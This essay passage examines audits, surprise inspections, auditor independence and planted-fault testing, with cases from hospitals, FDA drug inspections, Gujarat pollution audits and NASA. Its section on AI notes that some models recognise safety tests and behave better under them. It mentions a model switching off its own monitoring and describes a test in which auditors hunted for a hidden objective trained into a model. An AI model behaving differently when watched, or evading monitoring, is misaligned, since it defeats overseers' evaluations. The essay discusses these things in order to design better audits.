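Audits can add to clutter or reduce it, depending on what the auditors ask for. An auditor who finds a saw without a guard could ask for a guard, or for a new form on which someone confirms that the guard is there. *Audit masquerade*, a study by Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Rae, examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that organizations are told to make after an audit. Hutchinson discussed the study on The Safety of Work, a podcast that Provan and Rae host. The episode described the connection between audits and physical improvements as weak, and Hutchinson said that some of the audits were "very poorly calibrated" to the risks of day-to-day work.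 Audits can also "fail silently", leaving everyone reassured.

Bjelle and Sydnes found a similar mismatch in their Norwegian case study, *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*. The companies managed safety mostly through their workers' experience and wrote little down, while the auditors concentrated on formal documents.

Neither study shows that audits fail to prevent injuries. A corrective action is an auditor's request, and improving a document occasionally does change how people work. Researchers can compare completed surgical checklists with death rates, but they have no comparable data for these audits. When asked whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

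### What routine is good for

People who defend routine checks make some reasonable claims for them, even though calling a check a ritual usually means that it is useless. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The best-supported benefit is that routine keeps up a minimum standard. In one of the poorer hospitals in the 2009 study, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics work just as well when someone asks about them by rote. This benefit shrinks as the standard rises, which may partly explain Ontario's results. It also depends on people following the routine in hard cases. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when they are presumably most likely to forget something.

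A second claim is that a routine forces people to pause. All eight hospitals had to introduce a formal break for introductions and briefings, and Haynes and colleagues think it may have contributed to the results. At one hospital in a rich country, teams carried out all six measured steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7%. Something other than those six steps must have changed, and it could have been the conversation during the break. But the researchers didn't measure how well teams held the briefings, and one hospital's figures can move for many reasons. A pause also probably does little once people have learned to talk through it.

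Routine records help investigators later. Haddon-Cave used BAE Systems' own reports to count the Nimrod's open hazards, and investigators learned from Boeing's minutes why employees had wanted to play down MCAS. These records were useful because they contained details that investigators could check against the facts. An investigator can learn very little from a column of identical ticks. Ontario's hospitals produced years of compliance figures, but researchers still cannot tell from them what the teams did.

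The last claim is that a rule gives dissenters something to cite. A junior nurse may find it easier to say "we haven't done the time-out" than to tell a surgeon to slow down. This is plausible, and Urbach and colleagues cite a review that links checklists to better teamwork, but that link doesn't show that anyone stopped a dangerous operation. A rule helps a dissenter only if others can't bypass it, as Boeing seems to have done when it looked for another delegate.

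### When a rote check still catches an error

Inattention does the least damage when a checklist item has a definite answer that the checker has to go and find. A distracted nurse who counts sponges will still notice that one is missing, because the count will be wrong. But a distracted surgeon who is asked about critical events can say "nothing special", and nobody in the room has a number to check that against. The surgical checklist includes both kinds of item, so a team that rushes through it may keep most of the benefit of items like the sponge count but lose most of the benefit of open questions like the one about critical events.

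Timing also matters. When the team asks about antibiotics before the first cut, someone in the room can still give them. An auditor's finding goes to people who may be far from the hazard, and it can end up as a new form to fill out. A check can also help only where people make mistakes. Before the 2009 study, teams already used an oxygen monitor for 94% of patients, so asking about it could help only a few, but barely half of patients were getting their antibiotics properly.

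Finally, faking the check has to be harder than doing it. Saying the items aloud helps because colleagues can hear when one is skipped, although the teams that Vogts and colleagues studied still skipped many. It would help more if someone outside the team occasionally stood in the operating room with the same 19 items and compared what the team said with what it recorded. In the 2009 study, the fall in complications did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. But those teams knew they were in a study, and hospital staff who know when an observer is coming can follow the checklist more carefully that day.

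## Do surprise inspections find or prevent more than announced ones?

A factory or hospital can prepare for an inspector who gives notice. Unannounced inspections could help in three ways. Inspectors may find faults that staff would otherwise have hidden or fixed for the day. The threat of a visit may deter people from cutting corners in the weeks when no inspector comes. People may also behave better while an inspector is in the building, whether or not they expected the visit.

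Surprise visits probably find more faults than announced ones, at least where a bad result would have consequences. It is much less clear whether they prevent more harm between visits, and few researchers have measured this.

### When the threat of a visit is enough

A firm that cares only about money complies with a rule when

c < p × d × F

Here c is the cost of compliance, p is the chance of an inspection, d is the chance that the inspector detects a violation, and F is the penalty. The right-hand side is the firm's expected penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose compliance costs 100 a year, the penalty is 1,000, and the firm has a one in four chance of an inspection each year.

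| Visits | p | d | Expected penalty | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.25 | 0.8 | 200 | Yes |
| Announced | 0.25 | 0.2 | 50 | No |
| Announced, twice as often | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | Break-even |
| Surprise, half as often | 0.125 | 0.8 | 100 | Break-even |

Advance notice lowers d because the firm can clean up for a day, which may cost far less than complying all year. In this example, announced visits must be four times as frequent as surprise visits to deter the firm equally well.

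Unpredictable timing also affects p. If a factory knows that inspectors come every four years, its chance of a visit in the summer after an inspection is close to zero, and it can relax until the next one is due. But surprise won't deter a firm if the penalty is negligible.

### What inspectors find when nobody expects them

Finnish inspectors announce most of their visits to meat, fish and dairy plants. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, used records of 5,550 inspections to compare announced and unannounced visits. Among routine visits to plants that had passed their previous inspection, 16.2% of unannounced visits ended in a grade of "to be corrected", compared with 6.5% of announced ones. That grade means the inspector found a problem that impairs food safety or misleads consumers.

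These visits were not assigned at random, so inspectors may have chosen to surprise the plants they distrusted. But the pattern of faults suggests that advance notice mattered too. Failing grades for storage hygiene were about nine times as common on surprise visits as on announced ones, and failing grades for work clothing about eight times, and a plant can fix both problems in an afternoon. Failing grades for the plants' own sampling and testing, which are harder to fix at short notice, were only about twice as common.

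A randomized trial in Danish hospitals found no such difference between surprise and announced inspections. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) gave each of 23 public hospitals a date for a meeting about its inspection results, so all of them expected inspectors two days before the meeting. Inspectors came to 11 hospitals when expected and to the other 12 about three months early.

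Teams of a doctor and a nurse rated the hospitals on 113 indicators. The hospitals fell short on 4.0% of the ratings on surprise visits and 3.5% on announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ehlers and colleagues had expected 10% and 5%. Their results rule out a gap of 5 percentage points but not one of up to 2.5, which would still mean that surprise visits find far more faults than announced ones.

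The trial could test only detection, and only under unusual conditions. The organizers had agreed not to publish the hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so F was close to zero and the hospitals with notice had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm rumors that managers had decided to do nothing. If managers ignore a warning, inspectors will find much the same things on an announced visit as on a surprise one. The trial is therefore good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing is at stake, but weak evidence about hospitals that could lose their accreditation.

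Other countries have adopted short-notice or unannounced inspections anyway. Australia ran a trial of short-notice visits in 2017 and then made them compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has made unannounced visits since 2006.

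### Fewer deaths while the inspectors are there

In 2017 Barnett, Olenski and Jena used the American visits to study what happens to patients during inspections. They compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. All the patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people, and the inspections took place between 2008 and 2012.

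| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Inspection weeks | Surrounding weeks | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 points |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 points |

After adjustment for differences between patients, there was about one fewer death for every 830 admissions across all hospitals, or roughly 290 fewer deaths in the inspection weeks of those five years. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly twice that number. To check whether the fall was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times. The real dates gave a larger fall than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. The researchers could not explain how patients benefited. A common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest and two broader measures of patient safety showed no significant change.

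This is evidence that hospitals do better while inspectors are present. It does not show whether surprise helps inspectors detect faults, because the study had no announced visits for comparison and did not use the inspectors' findings. It also cannot measure deterrence directly, because all the hospitals faced the threat of a visit every week. But that threat apparently did not keep hospitals at their best all year, since they did better when inspectors arrived.

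### More visits or better-aimed ones

A regulator can also try to deter violations by inspecting more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that doubled the rate of pollution inspections for a group of industrial plants. The regulator assigned the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. Because the experiment changed how often inspectors came but not how much warning they gave, it doesn't test whether surprise inspections work better than announced ones.

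The extra visits seem to have gone to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That estimate comes from simulating a model of how plants and the regulator behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

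Small penalties help explain why random visits did so little. In a working paper with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters, which implies that F was small for an ordinary polluter. If F in the earlier example were 100 instead of 1,000, doubling the number of surprise visits would raise the expected penalty from 20 to 40, and the firm would still save money by polluting.

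Random visits let a regulator check its own judgment, a benefit this comparison leaves out. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. Inspectors who visit only the plants they suspect will miss the ones they wrongly trust, so a regulator could reasonably keep a few random visits.

### Drug factories in India and China

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American drug factories without warning. A witness from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told lawmakers at a hearing that foreign factories could get up to 12 weeks' notice, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists the practical reasons for this notice: visas, travel, translators, staff safety and the high cost of foreign inspections.

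From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut its notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing* credits the program with exposing widespread misconduct. But it also says the FDA chose sites where it already suspected serious problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the misconduct was exposed by the short notice. The FDA told GAO that it ended the program partly because it had no proper protocol or criteria for evaluating the results. Republicans on the committee later alleged that the agency had seen the program as an obstacle to working with India.

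An FDA pilot that began in March 2022 was supposed to supply the missing comparison between surprise and announced inspections. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the FDA planned about 250 inspections in India and China with no more than 72 hours' notice, and about 250 with at least eight weeks'. The pilot has moved slowly. The FDA decided to send two investigators on each surprise visit for safety, instead of the usual one, and in June 2024, 11 of its 16 investigator posts in the two countries were vacant. Early lessons from India were mostly practical. On two visits, investigators found another country's regulator already at work in the factory, and on another, the company had gone out of business.

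The pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025 and 62% in March 2026, when *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported on its progress. Without waiting for the results, the FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories making food, medicines and other medical products. It argued that foreign companies had enjoyed a double standard. It also noted that inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though the foreign factories had advance notice, which evidently doesn't hide every problem.

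*Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by Miller and Zeta, gives figures for the FDA's offices in the two countries. The counts of surprise visits below are calculated from its percentages.

| Office | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026, incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| India | 139 inspections, 47% unannounced (about 65) | 76 inspections, 87% unannounced (about 66) |
| China | 192 inspections, 19% unannounced (about 36) | 114 inspections, 61% unannounced (about 70) |

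Before fiscal 2026 was over, the FDA had made almost twice as many surprise drug inspections in China as in the previous year. In India the number had only just matched the previous year's, and the surprise share of inspections rose steeply mainly because announced visits fell from about 74 to about 10. Over the full year, the FDA made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries than in 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

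The agency may therefore be raising d while lowering p. This could be worthwhile. If surprise raises d from 0.2 to 0.8, as in the invented example, a regulator could halve its visits and still double the expected penalty. But nobody knows the real values of d for drug factories, and the pilot's comparison would be the best evidence on them. Other things also affect d, including who provides the interpreter. Investigators have generally relied on the factory for one, and the FDA postponed a separate pilot of independent interpreters to concentrate on the surprise visits.

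For foreign food, the drop in inspections is a bigger concern than whether they are announced, because a plant that expects no inspection has little reason to worry about a surprise one. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) found that inspections had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic.

The pandemic roughly shows what happens when p falls almost to zero, because the FDA paused most inspections in March 2020. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy. The analysis suggests that drug quality may have suffered. That would fit a deterrent effect, but the figures are hard to interpret. GAO found that the share of inspections with the FDA's worst rating rose from 13%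 in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, but the number of such ratings did not rise. The few inspections that went ahead were also more often at factories where the FDA had a specific concern.

### Breast implants and chemical weapons

European regulators turned to unannounced inspections after a fraud went undetected through years of announced ones. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, the German body that certified the company's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff had hidden the evidence before the visits. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

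In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers make an unannounced visit to each device manufacturer at least once every three years. The medical device regulation that took effect in 2021 made such visits compulsory but set the minimum at one every five years. In the invented example, a surprise visit every five years would still deter the firm, since surprise visits work there as long as they happen at least once every eight years.

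An announced visit could have caught PIP too, if the auditors had looked at different evidence. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not buying enough approved gel for the implants it sold. In its 2013 recommendation, the Commission asked auditors to make this check by comparing the amount of raw material with the number of finished products. Faking several years of a supplier's invoices is much harder than moving some barrels before a visit.

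The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the boldest surprise inspections on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, in another member country. The accused country cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the convention's executive council can vote to block a request within 12 hours. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside, which gives it about five days to clean up. Inspectors can watch traffic leaving the site in the meantime, and chemical traces are hard to remove, so the chance of detecting a violation may still be reasonably high.

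No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that requests one publicly accuses another of breaking the treaty, may have to reveal secret intelligence, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. It also invites a challenge in return. Members have been reluctant to use the procedure even against Syria, although inspectors doubted its chemical weapons declaration for years. The unused power may still deter some cheating, but a country that has seen no challenge inspections will reasonably put its chance of facing one close to zero.

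If inspectors chose sites at random, a visit would no longer imply that anyone suspected a problem. But the Gujarat experiment shows that many random visits go to places with little to find. Mixing random and targeted visits would make it harder to tell which ones were prompted by suspicion.

### Surprising a company and surprising a model

A frontier AI developer and its models could both be inspected without notice. To inspect the company, an auditor could arrive unannounced on a randomly chosen day, pick a recent decision to release a model, and ask for the test results, the internal messages about them, and an hour with the people who ran the tests. With a month's notice, the company could finish overdue tests and agree on an explanation for awkward results.

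Surprise matters less for records that a company cannot rewrite. If a developer automatically copies its test logs to an outside archive, an auditor can check in November what happened in March. Unannounced visits are best used to check things that leave no record, such as whether the engineers on duty know how to shut down a misbehaving model.

A developer would have fair concerns about trade secrets and security. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses similar concerns through "managed access". A country can, for example, cover sensitive equipment or have inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. An AI auditor could choose ten test records at random instead of copying all of them.

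Surprise is harder to achieve when testing an AI model. Safety tests usually place the model in an invented situation, and researchers have found that recent models can often distinguish these tests from ordinary use. Some behave better when they do. A good result may therefore describe only how the model behaves under inspection, much as a hospital's death rate during an inspection week describes the hospital at its most careful. Auditing the company unannounced would not solve this problem, because the model could still recognize the test.

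Auditors could make tests harder to recognize by taking tasks that people have already given to a model, removing private details, and having a new model do them. They could also compare a released model's test results with a sample of what it does for its users. If the model behaved worse in ordinary use, the tests would have been too easy to spot.

Ordinary use rarely includes the situations that worry people most, such as a chance for a model to switch off its own monitoring unnoticed. Nearly all the conversations in a random sample would be harmless, so the sample would have the same weakness as the random visits in Gujarat. Auditors would do better to concentrate on work in which a model has wide access and little supervision. Someone still has to invent situations to test for dangers that have not yet come up in real use, and the auditor can at least report how often the model seemed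 to recognize the test.

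## How can checkers be kept independent of those they check?

A surprise visit helps only if the inspector reports what it turns up, and an auditor who needs the factory's business next year has a reason to leave things out. The best evidence on removing that reason comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that ran at the same time as the one in which extra pollution inspections achieved little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the effects of changing how private auditors got their work and their pay.

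### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state pollution board. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and wrote a report. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors for filing false reports and close plants that didn't submit an audit.

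But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A full set of visits, samples and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then around $800. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly used them. Manufacturers sued to end the scheme, arguing that the board did nothing with the audits. They lost in 2010, and the judges told the board not to let the data "collect dust", according to a teaching case by Pande (2016).

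The researchers sent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements, a process called backchecking. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing a passing number is cheaper than measuring a very low one. Clean and dirty plants received the same verdict, and nobody acted on it.

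### Changing who chooses and who pays

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one.

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use an auditor picked by lot | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor |
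| Flat fee from a central pool | 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result | Plants paying for a good report |
| Backchecks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced, typically about ten days later | Invented readings |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter, 35,000 for the rest | Careless work |

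To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the backcheck for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged the scaled gaps separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor agreed with the backcheck.

The changes supported one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without auditing any better. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would weigh the risk of being caught by a backcheck against the business that a reputation for leniency brings in.

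False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a shortage of honest people was not the main problem with the old system.

Pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

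However, few additional plants met the legal limits. The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because honest audits made violations easier to detect but only those plants expected a serious penalty. When the board's inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% of the time for plants at over ten times the limit.

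The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Pay for accuracy may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began, although other things could have changed then too. Backchecks may also have mattered, since auditors who had recently had one became more truthful even at plants under the old system, where they had not expected anyone to check.

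Gujarat was in some ways a favorable place for the experiment. A second person can check a pollution reading by measuring again, and the regulator was willing to punish. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Did the reform last?

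Random assignment lasted, but it is unclear whether the auditors' honesty did. The board approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued the revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study. It included random assignment, set fees and rechecking by academic auditors, but 3ie does not list the bonus for accuracy among the changes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. An order summarized in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020.

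*Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Some of the audits' air readings did not match the state pollution control board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six audits estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not raised the missing estimates with the environmental auditors, and it kept the audit reports from the public.

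This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than the original backchecks, because readings taken on different days can differ without anyone lying. The state government also pointed out that its limits apply to concentrations, not total emissions. But the board's failure to follow up resembles the old system, and the state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018 while the board's workload was growing. A new round of independent backchecks would show whether the auditors are still reporting honestly.

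Other parts of India have adopted random assignment, but not always the safeguards that went with it. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) randomly picks auditors for plants in a middle pollution category, but it exempts plants that submit these audits from routine inspections, which could have served as a check on the auditors. National rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment, but they list audits that a plant commissions for itself among an auditor's duties and leave fees to later guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, notes that a government officer's report prevails if the officer and an auditor disagree. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) quotes a former state pollution board head who warned that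 audits achieve little unless the authorities act on them. Almost half the posts on India's state boards were vacant that year.

### Planting faults

A backcheck works only when there is something to measure twice. An airport screener may go years without seeing a bomb, so searching an ordinary bag again reveals very little about whether the screener would notice a bomb. The employer can learn more by planting a known fault and seeing whether the checker reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, who proposed paying monitors for reporting changes their employer had secretly made at random. The monitors cannot tell which cases are tests, so they have to check them all properly.

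Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real faults a checker missed. Suppose a manager plants 20 faults in a computer program, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If the real faults were as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewer caught about 75% of both, so there were about 40 real faults and about 10 remain. The estimate of missed faults will be too low if the planted ones are easier to spot.

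In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration lost the post. Two years later the network reported a failure rate of around 80% in another round of tests. The testers knew what screeners look for, so an ordinary smuggler might be caught more often. But the screeners' usual records could not have revealed the problem, because a screener reports nothing both when they miss everything and when there is nothing to find.

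Planting faults may improve checkers' performance as well as measure it. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Frequent planted faults might keep checkers looking carefully, though trained screeners may not behave like laboratory volunteers.

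In 2025 Anthropic tested four auditing teams by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asking them to discover it. Three teams could query the model and study its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find it. Passing such a test would be better evidence of an audit firm's ability than a list of its past clients.

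### Assigning someone to disagree

One remedy for the bias Leveson sees in safety cases is to have another team argue that the system is unsafe, which its members can do well only if they look for problems.

After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during its last flight, NASA engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommends that leaders play devil's advocate when everyone agrees, and gives the hypothetical example of a manager saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

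Experiments give this idea moderate support. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported in 1986 that groups working on a business problem made better recommendations when some members had to attack the others' proposals than when everyone sought consensus, though the consensus groups enjoyed the work more and accepted their decisions more readily. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. People can disregard objections more easily when they know the objector is playing a part.

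NASA's Flight Readiness Review was adversarial too, but its reviewers depended on the project's own data. An opposing team needs access to the original evidence and enough money to run its own test. Someone outside the project should also have to answer the team's objections in writing before the decision, because otherwise even excellent work by the team can have no effect.

### Giving objectors their own budget

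The Columbia board wanted to make technical disagreement part of NASA's permanent structure. The shuttle program set its own schedule and budget and granted waivers, which are exemptions from its technical requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Board member Stephen Turcotte said the program "should not be deciding its own margins," according to a news report by Warwick.

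The board recommended an independent technical authority that alone would grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the board's models was the US Navy's reactor program, which kept technical authority separate from program management and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force. The board credited it with helping to keep the failure rate of those launches to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. These records are encouraging, but the Navy and the Air Force differ from NASA and commercial companies in many other ways.

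NASA's first version came close to the recommendation. By May 2005 the chief engineer had delegated authority to 44 technical experts, who were funded from separate accounts and could make decisions without the chief engineer's consent, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). A new administrator soon moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centers. This put it closer to the daily work, but also to the people its holders might have to oppose. Some separation survived, since projects did not fund the technical authorities and engineering managers signed their appraisals, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), the agency's head argues that without separate lines of command, either schedule and cost or technical perfection would dominate.

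In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but this is weak evidence that the launch was safe, since earlier shuttles had also returned safely after being damaged by foam.

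The objection at least reached the top, whereas engineers' worried e-mails about Columbia never reached the managers running its mission. But the objectors lacked stop authority, the power to halt the launch without Griffin's consent. NASA's *Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that in 2017 the agency began examining whether its arrangements, including how it funded them, still met the Columbia board's intent.

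### Paying people to speak

Employees often know about a danger long before an auditor arrives, but reporting it can end their careers. Whistleblower laws can forbid retaliation, and some also offer a reward. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers.

In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Legal protection alone evidently doesn't make it safe for employees to expose fraud. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure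 or had lost responsibilities.

Whistleblower rewards are harder to arrange for safety, because a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone produces no money to share. American car safety law addresses this by giving whistleblowers a share of the penalties the regulator imposes. In 2021 the regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Such a law would offer employees little if the regulator rarely imposed penalties.

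### Does opposition make people hide things?

The main objection to all these designs is that people who see a checker as an opponent will tell it as little as possible. A pilot who misreads an altitude may be the only person who knows, so a regulator that punishes every such mistake will hear about very few of them.

The FAA set up a program for reporting mistakes in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Denmark gave its air traffic controllers similar guarantees in 2001, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The increase shows how much the controllers had not reported before, although more reports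 do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

Trust can also improve compliance. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found in 1994 that Australian nursing homes tended to improve after inspections when managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Inspectors may have been friendlier to homes that were already improving, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to trust.

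Self-policing seems to work best when regulators still inspect. In a 2010 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law. Companies were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment and if regulators inspected heavily. Companies with poor records were less likely to keep it. Inspections and threats are therefore separate policies, and a regulator can inspect often while making few threats.

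The Gujarat experiment supports both sides of this argument. Plants could not easily hide their pollution from someone who came to measure it, and the stricter audits worked. But around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. Confidential reporting also has gaps. NASA had an anonymous safety reporting system before the Columbia accident, yet the board found that dissenting opinions rarely moved up the hierarchy.

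### Matching the design to the danger

The right design depends on who knows about the danger and whether an outsider can observe it directly.

| Situation | Design that fits | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar sites, with something a second person can measure | Random assignment, set fees and backchecks | Collusion, or a regulator that ignores the reports |
| A rare danger that checkers almost never see | Planted faults | Tests that checkers can recognize |
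| One large decision that rests on a complicated argument | A team assigned to attack the argument | Dependence on the project's own data |
| Engineers who see the danger but answer to people with a deadline | A separate budget and chain of command | Leaders who overrule them |
| Managers who deliberately conceal a danger | Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Penalties too small or rare to pay for rewards |
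| Honest mistakes that only the people who made them notice | Confidential reporting | People who still fear punishment |

Random assignment is harder when auditors need months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors, which may not exist for a new technology.

A regulator can use both confidential reporting and strict audits if it keeps them separate. It can forgive a mistake that someone reports promptly and punish the same mistake if an auditor finds it concealed, as long as the people who receive confidential reports do not pass names to those who impose penalties. With MCAS, a protected reporting line to the FAA might have brought out the doubts of Boeing's delegates, but backchecks of finished aircraft would not have helped.

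## Have legally required AI audits become box-ticking?

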